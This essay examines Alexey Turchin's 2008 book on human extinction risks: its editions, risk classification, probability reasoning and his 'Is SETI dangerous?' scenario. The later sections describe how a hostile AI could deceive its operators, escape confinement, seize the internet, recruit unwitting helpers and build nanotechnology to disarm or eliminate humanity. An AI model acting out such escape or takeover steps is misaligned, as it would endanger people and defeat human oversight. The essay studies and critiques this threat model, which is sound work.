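# Alexey Turchin's "Structure of the Global Catastrophe" (2008) and its analysis of artificial intelligence

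## What is the book, and who wrote it?

*Structure of the Global Catastrophe: Risks of Human Extinction in the XXI Century* (in Russian, *Структура глобальной катастрофы*) is a 2008 book by the Russian writer Alexey Turchin about how humanity could die out this century. It is the second volume of a Russian series called "Dialogues about the Future", and a long part of it deals with artificial intelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who then directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote a preface. Lulu, a company that prints self-published books to order, sells an English version.

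Few people studied human extinction in 2008. Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a large English-language collection, came out that year, and its 25 contributors covered hazards from natural catastrophes and nuclear war to nanotechnology and artificial intelligence. Turchin, an independent researcher, wrote his book alone and in Russian.

### The terms

The "global catastrophe" of the title means an event that ends or threatens to end the human species. English-language writers mostly use two related terms, neither of which matches Turchin's exactly.

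An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm on a world scale, whether or not anyone survives; Bostrom and Cirkovic use the term for anything that could "wreak death and destruction on a global scale". A pandemic that killed a billion people and then ended would be a global catastrophe in their sense but not in Turchin's. A permanent world dictatorship would count as an existential catastrophe even though humanity would survive. The differences matter most when someone estimates a probability, since a fifty per cent chance of serious worldwide harm is a much weaker claim than a fifty per cent chance of extinction.

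Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual tasks people can. Superintelligence is an intelligence that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field.

Self-improvement is an AI system's redesign of itself to become better at further redesign. A program that gets better at chess by playing chess does not qualify, because playing better chess does not make it better at building chess programs. Takeoff is the period in which an AI system rises from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff might last days or months, and a slow one years or decades. The longer a takeoff lasts, the more time people have to notice and correct a fault in the system.

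Friendly AI is the American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for an AI whose goals remain good for humanity as it grows more capable, whether or not its manner is pleasant. A system that was courteous to all its users would still fail the definition if its goals would turn harmful once it had more power.

### The author

Turchin, whose first name appears in English as both Alexey and Alexei, comes from Moscow. According to *Alexei Turchin*, an undated profile by the Mormon Transhumanist Association, he was born in 1973, studied physics and art history at Moscow State University, and became active in the Russian transhumanist movement in 2007. Transhumanists hold that people should use technology to overcome ageing, death and other limits of the human body. If the 2007 date is right, the book comes from the very beginning of his public work on these questions. Neither this profile nor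 the other short biographies of him mention training in computer science.

Turchin knew the English-language literature well, because he had translated a good deal of it. He is on the advisory board of the Lifeboat Foundation, an organisation concerned with threats to human survival, which credits him with all the Russian translations on its website. Its profile of him, *Alexei Valerievich Turchin*, lists translations of an essay on AI as a factor in global risk, a paper analysing human extinction scenarios, and a primer on the doomsday argument, which infers from our place in the sequence of all human births that humanity may have less time left than we suppose. The profile is undated, but it describes *Structure of the Global Catastrophe* as a work in progress, so Turchin must have done these translations before he finished the book.

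The Lifeboat Foundation also quotes from his article "Is SETI dangerous?" (SETI is the search for extraterrestrial intelligence), which gives some idea of how he thinks about machines and extinction. Turchin argues that if a "seed AI" is possible, meaning a modest initial program that can improve itself, a distant civilisation could broadcast the source code of one by radio. The signal would open with video that taught the senders' language and promised great benefits to anyone who ran the code. A naive civilisation would run the code, which would then eliminate that civilisation. The argument is speculative throughout, but Turchin sets it out in practical steps, including how the receivers would recognise the end of each line and picture in the video.

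His other early writing includes a Russian novel, *Walk in the Forest*, about an attempt to create a world without suffering.

He has worked on both extinction and life extension ever since. According to the Arch Mission Foundation's *Alexey Turchin*, he has worked since 2010 at the Foundation Science for Life Extension in Moscow, and he founded Digital Immortality Now, a startup that collects data about a person in the hope of one day bringing that person back to life. He listed both organisations as his affiliations in *Approaches to the Prevention of Global Catastrophic Risks* (2018), a paper that sorts ways of averting catastrophe into a main plan and its backups. The Mormon Transhumanist Association describes a similar strategy for his own survival, in which Plan A is to defeat ageing, Plan B is cryonics (freezing the dead for later revival), Plan C is digital immortality, and Plan D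 relies on the idea that some version of a person always survives somewhere in a multiverse.

The two interests are closely connected, because someone who expects technology to abolish death within decades has a personal reason to worry that the same technology will kill everyone first. *Futurology. XXI Century* (Batin and Turchin, 2012) is organised around the choice between physical immortality and global catastrophe, which it says will perhaps fall in this century.

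Turchin has also tried to draw the field's attention to Russia, his own country. In *Russian x-risks newsletter, summer 2019*, the first of a series, he argued that a future global catastrophe could well have some connection with Russia, because the country combines high technological capability with poor management and a high tolerance for risk. He pointed out that most work on prevention takes place in the United States, Britain and Sweden, and that good policy there may not help if the disaster starts elsewhere.

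Readers who search for the surname can easily confuse Alexey Turchin with Peter Turchin, a different person who helped to found cliodynamics. Walker, in *Peter Turchin — Why Societies Fall Apart*, describes that field as the use of big data and mathematical models to find patterns in history. Despite its title, Peter Turchin's *End Times* (2023) is about political disintegration and rivalry among elites, not human extinction.

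### The editions and their dates

The year 2008 is reasonably firm for the Russian text and doubtful for the English version.

The best evidence for the Russian text comes from the Future of Humanity Institute's records of its members' publications, which date both the preface and the book to 2008. One of the entries for Bostrom (2008), *Parenthetical Word*, calls the work an "online book". In *A map typology of human extinction risks*, a later post introducing one of his diagrams, Turchin writes that he was working on the Russian book in 2008 and took it to a geologist, a family friend, for review. The Lifeboat Foundation linked to a Russian text of the book while still describing it as unfinished. This evidence is consistent with a text that was available online in or around 2008 while Turchin continued to revise it, but it does not show that a printed volume appeared that year.

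The Institute named I. V. Sledzevsky and V. Prajd as the editors. In one place it called them the editors of the series, so they may not have edited Turchin's text in detail. "Prajd" transliterates the Russian surname Прайд, which sounds like the English word "pride". The name appears in its fullest form, "Valery Prajd", in another entry for Bostrom's preface.

An editor with the same surname and initial worked on a second book in the series, Prajd and Korotayev (2008), *Новые технологии и продолжение эволюции человека* ("New Technologies and the Continuation of Human Evolution"). Its subtitle includes the phrase "transhumanist project of the future", so the series had ties to the movement in which Turchin was active. The Moscow publisher LKI published the book as a 320-page hardcover. Medvedev's review of it, *Технологические перспективы* ("Technological Prospects"), attributes the series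 to the Centre for Civilizational and Regional Studies and gives the imprint as LKI/URSS.

LKI is therefore the most likely publisher for a printed edition of Turchin's volume too, but this is an inference from the series. The Institute's entries list neither a publisher nor a page count for the Russian edition. Their note "pp. 22" refers to the preface, and must be either its page number or its length.

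The English version can be dated only to 2008 or later. The Institute listed it as Turchin (2008), *Structure of the global catastrophe*, published by Lulu, with a link to an Amazon listing. But its entry for Bostrom (2008), *Parenthetical word*, has the same link, and the details there describe the Russian series. Whoever compiled the list seems to have treated the two editions as one book, and may have given the Lulu edition the year of the Russian text. The Russian original was still changing in 2008, so a complete English translation that year is possible but would have been quick work.

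This matters when working out who published an idea first. An idea in the 2008 Russian text could have reached Russian readers that year, but the same idea in the Lulu edition may not have been available in English until later.

### Bostrom's preface and its odd title

The Institute's records list Bostrom's contribution as "Parenthetical Word", a title no native speaker would choose for a preface. It was most likely translated into Russian and back. The Russian phrase *vvodnoe slovo* literally means "introductory word" and can be used for opening remarks, but it is also the grammatical term for a parenthetical expression, such as "of course" or "however" set off by commas. A translator who took the grammatical sense from a dictionary would produce "Parenthetical Word". The piece was therefore probably called something like "Introductory Remarks", and the English title is no clue to its contents.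 The preface does show that Bostrom knew of the book and was willing to put his name in it, which bears on Turchin's contact with Oxford.

### The companion book

Turchin published a second book on the end of the world in the same year, for a general audience. Turchin (2008), *Война и еще 25 сценариев конца света* ("War and 25 More Scenarios of the End of the World"), is a 320-page paperback from the publisher Evropa. It is easy to confuse with *Structure of the Global Catastrophe* because the two share an author, year and subject. The hardcover by Prajd and Korotayev in the "Dialogues" series also has 320 pages, which could cause further confusion. Neither page count is that of *Structure of the Global Catastrophe*.

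The 2012 volume with Mikhail Batin is a third, separate work, a large-format hardcover of 263 pages. Turchin had four more years of reading and argument behind him when it appeared, so it may not reflect what he thought in 2008.

### Which text to rely on

In an undated comment on a forum for effective altruists, Turchin called "Structure of the Global Catastrophe" "my Russian book" and wrote that his attempts to translate it "didn't work well", so he was slowly turning its contents into articles instead. An awkward sentence in the Lulu edition may therefore reflect the translation rather than his thinking, and the Russian text is a better guide to what he meant in 2008.

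The articles are clearer, and Turchin wrote them for English-speaking researchers, but he wrote them years later and could have changed his mind by then. This account relies on what Turchin and others have written about the book, and on his later books, diagrams and papers, rather than on the Russian text or the Lulu edition. An idea found only in one of those later works is not evidence of what the 2008 book contained.

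## How does the book divide up the ways humanity could die out, and how does it estimate their chances?

In a September 2008 post on the Lifeboat Foundation's blog, Turchin wrote that the book's aim was to investigate how different scenarios of global risk "could interact in time", since all of them could happen in the twenty-first century. This aim best explains the word "structure" in the title. In a plain list, each danger is considered separately, and the total risk is roughly the sum of the entries. If dangers can follow one another, their order also matters. A nuclear war that would leave many survivors today might kill everyone if an earlier disaster had driven the last people into a few shelters at known locations.

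That example comes from "Refuges and bunkers", a passage of the book that Turchin posted on the same Lifeboat Foundation blog in October 2008. The passage is part of the 390-page manuscript's discussion of prevention. Neither the passage nor the September announcement lists the chapters or gives a probability of extinction, but they do show how Turchin reasoned that year. His other posts from those months show which dangers he took seriously and what he counted as evidence.

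### Sorting the dangers

Turchin divides bunkers into types and considers what could go wrong with each. A bunker can preserve most of a civilisation's culture and technology, or only human life. It can be the only one or one of many, and it can live off stores or produce what it needs. One accident can destroy a lone bunker, while several bunkers may fight over whatever is left outside. A bunker large enough to go on developing technology faces the same dangers as the civilisation it replaced, and one that cannot do so will probably decline. Most of these choices involve trade-offs, which makes the passage more useful than a simple recommendation to build shelters.

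We can classify any danger of extinction by whether nature or people cause it, whether it is possible now or needs technology that does not exist yet, and whether it kills alone or in combination with other dangers. Turchin's examples from 2008 are hard to classify as natural or human-caused. In the September post he describes the theory of Drobyshevsky, a Russian researcher who thinks that hydrogen and oxygen in the ice of Jupiter's moon Callisto could explode and bombard the Earth with comets. Drobyshevsky wanted to send a space mission there, and Turchin wrote to warn him that, if the theory was right, drilling into the ice could set off the explosion.

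Another case came from Aranovich, the geologist who reviewed the book. He told Turchin that his group had designed a ten-ton probe, heated by radioactive decay, that could melt 1,000 kilometres into the Earth in a month. Turchin thought the main danger was that the probe would create a supervolcano. He did not vouch for these unproven ideas and asked for international checks on them.

In both cases nature supplies the destructive energy and people release it, so whether the catastrophe counts as natural or man-made depends on whether we mean the source of the energy or the trigger. The trigger affects any estimate of the odds, because we can learn very little from a long record of natural eruptions about eruptions that drilling might start.

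Sorting by technology has a different weakness, which is that it can separate risks with a common cause. Turchin's worst case for a new arms race was a doomsday machine, a weapon that would destroy everyone if an enemy attacked its owner. He thought it would appeal most to a weaker state, especially one whose missiles could no longer get through an opponent's defences. The weapon might be an enormous cobalt bomb, a large stockpile of anthrax or an artificial supervolcano. A list arranged by technology would put these in three places, although the same political pressure could produce any of them, and someone who wanted to prevent all three would do better to start from that pressure.

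AI belongs with the man-made dangers that depend on future technology, but Turchin's discussion of bunkers treats it as both a threat and a tool. He lists it with terrorists, nanorobots and leaks among the things that could destroy a large bunker from inside. Later he suggests that a bunker equipped with AI, nanorobots and biotechnology might eventually manage without people and give rise to a purely computer civilisation. He also distinguishes shelters against disease from shelters against an opponent with any intelligence at all. An island under strict quarantine might be enough against a disease that does not spread through the air, but it would be much less use against an enemy looking for survivors, such as a hostile AI.

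The categories also mix causes with outcomes. A reader of *A map typology of human extinction risks*, Turchin's later post about one of his diagrams, complained that he had grouped the collapse of civilisation with human extinction. Turchin replied that collapse makes extinction more likely, and proposed showing such events separately as "second level risks". I think this is the right fix for a project about sequences, since many of the events that matter will not kill everyone alone. But it risks double counting, because "collapse" and "extinction after a collapse" overlap, so their probabilities can't simply be added. The boundaries are still loose in more recent work. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review article, notes that global catastrophic risk has no single crisp definition.

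Turchin himself gave the best reason to doubt that any such list is complete. He was surprised at how easily he had heard of Aranovich's probe, from a family friend who did not work on extinction and did not fully see the design as a threat. He wondered how many more ways of destroying humanity scientists in other fields knew about. The anecdote shows that his list depended partly on whom he happened to talk to, though not that many real dangers are missing, since the probe may not be one.

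### Estimating without a record

Nobody can estimate the chance of human extinction by counting past cases, as an insurer does with house fires, because it has never happened and no one would be left to record it if it did.

One possible substitute is Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of an event from past trials, even if the event has never occurred. In July 2008 a contributor to the Lifeboat Foundation's blog announced a conference paper that would apply the rule to global risks. If an event has not happened in *n* years, and we start with no view about how frequent it is, the chance of at least one occurrence in the next *m* years is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). Our species is roughly 300,000 years old, so the rule gives a chance of about 0.03 per cent that it will go extinct in the 92 years from 2008 to the end of the century.

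For extinction by nuclear weapons, however, we would start counting in 1945. By 2008 there had been 63 years without such an event, so the same formula gives 92/156, or 59 per cent. Neither figure deserves much trust. The long record mostly covers a world without the dangerous technologies, and the short one has so few years that its result depends almost entirely on the initial assumption of ignorance.

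Even the long record may mislead us. In December 2008 Turchin recommended Milan Cirkovic's chapter on observation selection effects in Bostrom and Cirkovic. These are biases that arise because only some situations contain observers. If each of a thousand planets had a 90 per cent chance of losing all its life before intelligence evolved, about a hundred would survive, and the inhabitants of every one would find no such disaster in their past. If the chance were 10 per cent, about nine hundred would survive, and their inhabitants would find the same thing. So the inhabitants could not tell from a clean record alone whether the chance of disaster had been high or low.

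Turchin took this further in his own article, which he presented on the Lifeboat Foundation's blog. He argued that we could be at the end of a long stable period, that some catastrophes may be "long overdue", and that the environment may be more fragile than it looks. He reasoned that because intelligence evolves very rarely, some critical conditions on Earth may be close to the limits of stability, and a small human influence could push them past those limits.

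The selection effect does make past safety weaker evidence of future safety, but it doesn't show that the future is dangerous. Calling a disaster "overdue" makes sense if pressure builds up over time, as it might in a volcano, but a long gap between random events doesn't make the next one more likely. The selection effect also applies mainly to disasters that would have prevented us from existing, and sometimes there is other evidence that it doesn't distort. The Moon's craters, for example, show roughly how often large objects have struck this part of the solar system, whatever happened to life on Earth.

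### The Doomsday argument

Turchin certainly knew the Doomsday argument, which uses our place in the order of human births to estimate how long humanity is likely to last, but he does not mention it in his 2008 posts about the book.

Suppose our birth rank is a random draw from all the humans who will ever be born. Then there is a 95 per cent chance that we are not among the first 5 per cent. About 100 billion people have been born so far. If those births make up more than 5 per cent of the total, the total is less than 20 times 100 billion, or 2 trillion. So we can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1.9 trillion births remain.

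This is less alarming than it sounds, because 1.9 trillion births would take about 14,000 years at roughly 135 million a year. The book is about the twenty-first century, so the chance that the last birth comes before 2100 is more relevant. On the same assumption, the chance that humanity ends within the next *m* births, after *n* births so far, is *m*/(*n* + *m*). At the same birth rate, there would be about 12.4 billion births in the 92 years from 2008, which gives a chance of 12.4/112.4, or about 11 per cent.

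That is almost exactly Laplace's formula, with births in place of years. Counting births instead of years raises the estimate from 0.03 per cent to 11 per cent, because a large share of all births happened recently. The argument provides no basis for choosing one unit over the other.

The philosopher John Leslie defended a more careful version, which starts from ordinary estimates of the danger and then adjusts them. Suppose we initially think there is a 1 per cent chance that only 200 billion people will ever live and a 99 per cent chance that 200 trillion will. Any particular birth rank among the first 200 billion is a thousand times more probable if the total is 200 billion, because there are a thousand times fewer possible ranks. This changes the odds of the smaller total from 1 to 99 to 1,000 to 99, raising its probability from 1 per cent to about 91 per cent. A critic can reply that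 we were also a thousand times more likely to exist if 200 trillion people will live, which would cancel the adjustment and return the probability to 1 per cent. Philosophers still disagree about whether our existence counts as evidence in this way.

The main objection concerns the reference class, the group from which we are supposedly a random draw. It might be *Homo sapiens*, it might also include earlier human species or future digital minds, or it might include only people who have heard of the Doomsday argument. If a million people have heard of it, the same reasoning gives 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 20 million ever will, which could come true simply because people lost interest. The choice is arbitrary, and it changes both the number and the event it describes. If our descendants changed so much that they no longer counted as human, the class would end without anyone dying.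 I therefore wouldn't use the 11 per cent as an estimate of the chance of extinction.

### What the numbers are worth

In some of his 2008 writing, Turchin gave no probability. In November he posted an essay on the Lifeboat Foundation's blog about whether someone could ignite a fusion explosion inside a giant planet such as Jupiter. He said it was not a scientific article, and concluded that nobody could rule out the technical possibility. He put it among events that are very improbable but could have infinitely large consequences.

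This is a reason to check the physics, but it doesn't help rank dangers, because any chance above zero multiplied by an infinite loss gives an infinite expected loss. A planetary explosion would therefore rank equal to an engineered pandemic, however much more likely the pandemic was.

Years later, a reader of *A map typology of human extinction risks* asked where the probabilities on that diagram came from. Turchin answered that the digits were "more or less arbitrary". He meant them to show that the risks were high and growing, with a total of around 50 per cent, in line with the estimates of Leslie (30 per cent in 200 years) and the astronomer Martin Rees (50 per cent in 100 years).

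Leslie's and Rees's estimates agree less than they seem to. At a constant rate, Leslie's 30 per cent in 200 years is about 16 per cent a century, a third of Rees's figure. Leslie's estimate is also usually given as 30 per cent over five centuries, which would be about 7 per cent a century. Rees was writing about the survival of our present civilisation, which could end much more easily than the whole species, so the 50 per cent total rests mostly on his judgement about a different event.

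In the same reply, Turchin explained that a probability can only express our "relative stake" on one scenario or another, since extinction would be a unique event with no observers afterwards. If he gave one danger ten times the weight of another, we would learn which he thought deserved more attention, but not how likely either was. He later moved further from probabilities. In *Global catastrophic and existential risks communication scale* (2021), Turchin and Denkenberger called them problematic for existential risks, partly because they are ambiguous, and proposed a colour-coded scale modelled on the Torino scale for asteroids.

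The firmest numbers in the bunker passage are ones an engineer could check. Turchin notes that the ground gets about 30°C hotter with each kilometre of depth, and infers that a bunker deeper than one kilometre would need huge cooling plants on the surface. He puts the useful life of a reactor at 30 to 50 years at most, and says a modern submarine can stay out for a year at best. He also says a thousand people would be needed to pass on the basic human trades, and gives a reason for this figure but no calculation.

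Turchin also argues that a limited number of bunkers, each with a certain chance of contamination, fixes the maximum survival time of humanity. If each of *n* bunkers has a chance *p* of failing each year, independently of the others, the last one fails on average after about (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*)/*p* years. To take invented figures, ten bunkers with a 2 per cent chance of failure would last about 145 years. Sturdier bunkers help far more than extra ones, since halving the chance of failure doubles the time to about 290 years, while doubling the number of bunkers to twenty adds only about 35 years.

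The result is an average, though, not the maximum Turchin claims, and it assumes that nobody repairs a bunker, builds a new one or goes back to the surface. It also assumes that bunkers fail independently, which is doubtful because, as Turchin himself notes, trade between them would spread contamination and an enemy who knew their locations could strike them all at once.

### Errors of reasoning

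Yudkowsky (2006), whose work Turchin had translated, begins *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* by observing that hardly anyone wants to destroy the world, so whoever did it would probably be astonished to find out. Aranovich's probe fits this well. Turchin asked whether anyone had analysed its safety, and the answer was no. Perhaps the question seemed unnecessary because there was no plan to build the probe, but a group that waits until the money arrives to ask about safety will by then have good reasons not to want a bad answer.

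A second error is to prepare for the previous disaster. Turchin's example is the shelters that Russia built in the 1930s against gas attack, which turned out to be useless against heavy demolition bombs. He sees this as a general problem with long-term protection. A more durable and versatile bunker takes longer to build, so people have to start it earlier, when they know less about the danger it will face, and it can be out of date by the time anyone needs it. The main idea of the book's shorter version, *War and 25 More Scenarios of the End of the World*, is that our inability to predict the future "is equal to the end of the ...". Taken literally this is false, since people have always been bad at prediction and are still here, but it is more plausible for technologies that could kill everyone the first time they go wrong.

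People also tend to stop at the worst outcome they can easily picture. In the September post, Turchin said that people commonly name nuclear war as the worst result of a new Cold War. He disagreed, because in most realistic scenarios a nuclear war would leave some people alive. He worried more about a new arms race, which could quickly produce much more destructive weapons.

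## What AI catastrophes does the book describe?

Turchin's 2008 posts about the book do not specify which AI catastrophes its chapter on AI describes, when it predicts AGI will arrive, or how probable it considers an AI disaster to be. The best dated evidence of what he feared from AI that year is *Is SETI dangerous?* (Turchin, 2008), an article he posted on 12 April 2008 about the danger of running a program broadcast from space. The book's title and a link to it appear directly under his name, but the article does not say whether the book contains the same material, so it shows what he believed that year and not what is in the book.

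The article describes two AI catastrophes. In the first, people write an AI and get its goals wrong. In the second, they receive an AI by radio from another civilisation and run it. Turchin took the first from Yudkowsky and treated it briefly, as background to the second. He worked out the second in 15 steps.

### An AI that people write

The home-made catastrophe starts with a seed AI. Turchin's definition in this article adds that the program's primary goal stays the same while it improves itself. The unchanged goal matters as much as the improvement. While the program is weak, its makers can see that it is doing the wrong thing and rewrite it, but if its goal stays the same, the original mistake will still be there when the program has become too capable for them to rewrite.

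Turchin includes the fixed goal in the definition without arguing for it. One argument for it is that a system judging each proposed change by its present goal would reject a change to that goal, because the altered version would serve the present goal less well. For example, a program with the goal of keeping a hospital's waiting list short would reject a new goal under which the list might grow. But this argument applies only to a system that contains a definite goal and checks each change against it beforehand, and an AI might improve itself without that design.

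Turchin also expects people to hurry, because if the first AI to take off wins everything, a group that spends another year checking its program's goals may lose to a group that doesn't. He mentions this race only briefly here, but relies on it heavily in discussing signals from space.

Turchin gives only one date range for AI in the article, saying that humanity may have its own in 10 to 30 years, or between 2018 and 2038. He doesn't derive the range. He uses it to argue that we can wait before running anything we receive from space, and a wait of 15 or 25 years makes little difference to that argument. The early end of the range passed without an AI of the kind he meant. He gives no probability for either catastrophe.

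### A program that people receive

The idea of a dangerous program from space was already decades old. Supercluster, a space magazine, traces it to *A for Andromeda*, a 1961 BBC television series that the astronomer Fred Hoyle created and wrote with John Elliot. In Turchin's summary, astronomers receive a computer design and a program for it. The machine produces a genetic code, from which people grow an intelligent girl. She and the machine develop weapons technology for the military until the hero realises that the machine is hostile and destroys it. The roboticist Hans Moravec described something closer to Turchin's version in *Mind Children* (1988), in which a downloaded AI promises its owner new opportunities, copies itself millions of times, destroys the owner and uses the planet to transmit itself further.

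The physicist Richard Carrigan then worried that a signal might infect the home computers of volunteers helping to analyse radio data. Programmers replied that computers keep data apart from programs, so a recorded signal would not run, and that the code for a particular machine is so specific to it that nobody on another planet could guess it.

Neither reply works against Turchin's scenario, because the senders do not have to guess anything about our computers. They send us a computer first, and people decide to run the program.

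In his version, a beacon attracts attention, perhaps a star whose light the senders block and release every few minutes. A weaker radio source nearby transmits pictures encoded as ones and zeros, repeating them so that the receivers can remove the noise. Turchin argues that any civilisation with a radio receiver would understand pictures, since eyes have evolved independently several times on Earth, and would also recognise the parts of a radio. The senders can therefore show a photograph of a transistor or a resistor next to a symbol for it, and once they have introduced enough symbols, they can draw a circuit.

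The circuit they draw is a Post machine, a very simple theoretical computer that reads and writes marks on a tape and has only six commands. Turchin thinks its full diagram would need a few dozen transistors or logic elements. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other, given enough time and memory, so people could simulate the machine on an ordinary computer instead of building it, then run whatever program came next in the signal.

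Turchin argues for all of these steps, and most of them are reasonable, but his claim that even the most complex program would run "quite quickly" on a simulated Post machine is weak. The machine has to move along its tape one cell at a time to reach each piece of data. With a gigabyte of data on the tape, the average distance between two random places is about 2.7 billion cells, so even at a trillion steps a second the machine could look something up only a few hundred times a second. An ordinary desktop computer can do so millions of times a second. Turchin suggests that the primitive machine could instead produce the description of a faster one, which people could then simulate.

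His scenario also requires the program to be small. He suggests that a seed AI might take up only hundreds of kilobytes, and that the whole message, including the computer and the bait, might be less than a gigabyte. His evidence is the human baby, which he treats as a seed AI. He puts the human genome at 500 megabytes and the share responsible for the brain at 3 per cent, which gives 15 megabytes, or less without the DNA that does nothing. The comparison leaves out the living cell, the womb and the years of upbringing that a genome needs to produce a brain.

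Present AI systems partly support him. The largest version of Llama 3.1, a language model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. The code that trained it is much smaller, but was useless without an enormous quantity of text. An alien seed could therefore be small if it could learn from material its recipients gave it, and Turchin says the bait must persuade people to supply data about the Earth.

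The message's size may not matter much. At a thousand bits a second, a gigabyte takes about three months to receive and 810 gigabytes takes about 205 years, which is a long wait for astronomers but a short one for a sender whose signal has been travelling for a million years.

### Why somebody would run it

Turchin lists four kinds of bait. The senders could admit that the program is an AI but falsely present it as a gift that will solve our medical and energy problems. They could promise whoever runs it power over everyone else who has received it. They could warn of an enemy and invite us to build a device to protect ourselves. Or they could pose as researchers who want an AI to study our world and report back. He also imagines a message that looks like someone else's private correspondence, which people would decode because it seemed not to be meant for them.

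He considers the bait less dangerous than the possibility that many independent groups will receive the same message. Suppose the world learns that a signal is coming from the Andromeda galaxy and that the Americans may already be decoding it. Other countries will build radio telescopes and point them at Andromeda, for fear of missing a strategic advantage. If the Americans swear that they haven't run the program and beg others not to, their rivals will conclude that the Americans have already gained something from it and want to keep it. The rivals need only the coordinates of the source, not a leaked copy of the message.

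The arithmetic supports Turchin's argument. If each of *N* groups independently has a chance *p* of running the program, the chance that at least one runs it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Turchin imagines tens of thousands of people with access to the code. With ten thousand groups and a chance of one in a thousand for each, the chance that somebody runs it is 99.995 per cent. With ten groups and the same chance for each, it is about 1 per cent.

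The groups would not really be independent, since a convincing public warning would make all of them more careful at once. Many people who had the code would also be unable to decode it. This is still the best-supported part of the chain. It requires only that a large number of people fail to agree unanimously, even if none of them is unusually stupid or malicious, and it would apply to any dangerous program that anyone could copy.

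Turchin notes that a message could also kill us without containing a program. His example is an instruction to squeeze ten kilograms of plutonium together quickly to obtain a new source of energy, which would cause a nuclear explosion. A civilisation might broadcast such advice to remove future competitors. This trap seems much less dangerous than the AI, because physicists would recognise it and one explosion would not end humanity. He presumably has in mind some technology whose danger we don't yet understand.

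### From a running program to human extinction

The first 12 of Turchin's 15 steps mostly concern radio, computers and international rivalry. The last three contain his claims about AI, which he supports with much less argument.

Turchin first addresses the objection that we could switch an AI off or keep it in a sealed box. He thinks people believe this because they have no experience of AI, and so underestimate its power and overestimate their own control. An AI could deceive us as an adult deceives a child. Once on the internet, it could take over the whole network and learn everything it needed about life on Earth within hours or days. It could then earn money online, order biological materials by post, recruit people who did not know what they were doing, and develop advanced nanotechnology. He bases the timing on Yudkowsky's estimate that an AI would need weeks to get its own physical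 infrastructure.

A program could plausibly spread as fast as the first stage requires, though it is less plausible that it could take control that quickly. In January 2003 the SQL Slammer worm, a 376-byte program, infected most of the computers vulnerable to it within about ten minutes. But it reached perhaps 75,000 machines, all with the same unpatched flaw, and taking over the whole internet would require exploiting a great many different flaws at once. Turchin assumes that a sufficiently intelligent program would find them.

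The second stage rests on a scenario of Yudkowsky's in which an AI works out how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make them to order, and persuades somebody to mix the vials that arrive. The mixture forms simple molecular machinery, which the AI uses to build better machinery. Yudkowsky guessed, and said he was guessing, that this would take about a week after the AI solved protein folding. Part of his premise came true in the early 2020s, when DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of most known proteins with useful accuracy, but molecular machinery did not follow within a week. This doesn't refute the scenario, because AlphaFold only predicts shapes, but it shows that folding was not the only obstacle. Designing proteins that work together as a factory is a separate problem, and experiments with real materials take time however fast the designer thinks.

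After this, the AI would no longer need people. Turchin doesn't think it would necessarily want to kill them, but he is sure they would fight it, and it might kill them if they did. At the very least, it would have to disarm them completely. It would then turn the matter of the solar system into a transmitter like the one that had sent it, and might use people as raw material.

The second cause of death is more important than the first because it doesn't depend on how people behave. People would die because the AI was taking apart the planet they live on. Their bodies would be of little use to it as material, since all of them together weigh less than a trillionth as much as the Earth.

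In this catastrophe, unlike the one caused by a human-built AI, the program does exactly what its alien designers intended, and no human has specified a goal badly. Even a perfect method for giving an AI good goals would not make the alien program safe, because the people running it would have had no part in writing it.

### How likely is a hostile signal?

Turchin observes that a defender has to close every hole in a system's security, while an attacker needs to find only one. He adds that he has an IQ of 120 and spent about a month on the problem, whereas the senders might be vastly more intelligent and have had millions of years. This is a fair warning against dismissing the danger because of a mistake in one of his steps. But it shows only that we might be vulnerable and isn't evidence that anyone is attacking.

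Turchin argues that attackers exist by comparing the message to a virus. A civilisation that runs the program starts transmitting signals that infect others. If one civilisation in billions starts the process, it spreads at nearly the speed of light and nobody can stop it. Turchin suggests that it could start without malice, if a harmless research project designed to report back to its home planet went wrong and turned into something like a cancer.

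Turchin also concludes that an infected civilisation would send about a million times as many signals as a healthy one. He estimates that humanity spends a few tens of millions of dollars a year on SETI, about a millionth of its resources, while an infected civilisation would devote tens of per cent of its resources to transmitting, as living things do to reproduction. One infected civilisation among a million healthy ones would therefore account for half of all the signals we might hear.

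More generally, if a fraction *f* of civilisations are infected and each sends *r* times as many signals as a healthy one, the dangerous share of all signals is *fr*/(*fr* + 1 − *f*). With *r* at a million, the share is a half if one civilisation in a million is infected, and a tenth of one per cent if one in a billion is. Nobody has any evidence about *f*. For *r*, Turchin compares an infected civilisation's spending on sending signals with our spending on SETI, nearly all of which goes on listening. A healthy civilisation that only listens sends nothing, so the true ratio could be far higher than a million. The reasoning about the mix of signals is good, but there may be no signals.

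Turchin considers the objection that this account makes aliens too human, since their minds could be so different from ours that we cannot predict what they would do. He replies that we can only receive radio signals from civilisations that build radio transmitters, and those must understand electronics and computing much as we do. Among the programs they send, we are most likely to receive the ones that spread best. This argument from selection works well for technology but less well for motives, because a civilisation could send strong signals for reasons we haven't thought of. He is too quick to claim that self-replication is the only reasonable motive for sending code into space.

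Turchin thinks there are probably no senders within reach. He guesses that at most one star in 10^30 gives rise to intelligent life. The observable universe has far fewer stars than that, so we would very likely be alone in it. He bases the figure on an analogy with his own brain, which makes up about one part in 10^30 of the solar system's mass, but this ratio has no bearing on how often intelligence evolves. His better argument is that the Earth formed late. Intelligent life could have appeared elsewhere billions of years earlier, and if it had, it might have prevented ours from arising.

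According to Turchin, the most serious objection is that an advanced civilisation could fill its galaxy with self-replicating robots, which could do anything a signal could do, far more reliably. At a hundredth of the speed of light, they would cross our galaxy in about 10 million years, about a thousandth of its age. No such robots have interfered with us, so there is probably nobody in our galaxy who would want to attack by radio.

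That leaves senders tens or hundreds of millions of light years away. They might have to modulate the light of an entire galactic nucleus to reach us, and a civilisation able to do that could probably also build ships that travel at nearly the speed of light. Turchin accepts that these considerations greatly reduce the likelihood of an attack, but he still puts it above zero because we don't know all the possible aims and circumstances.

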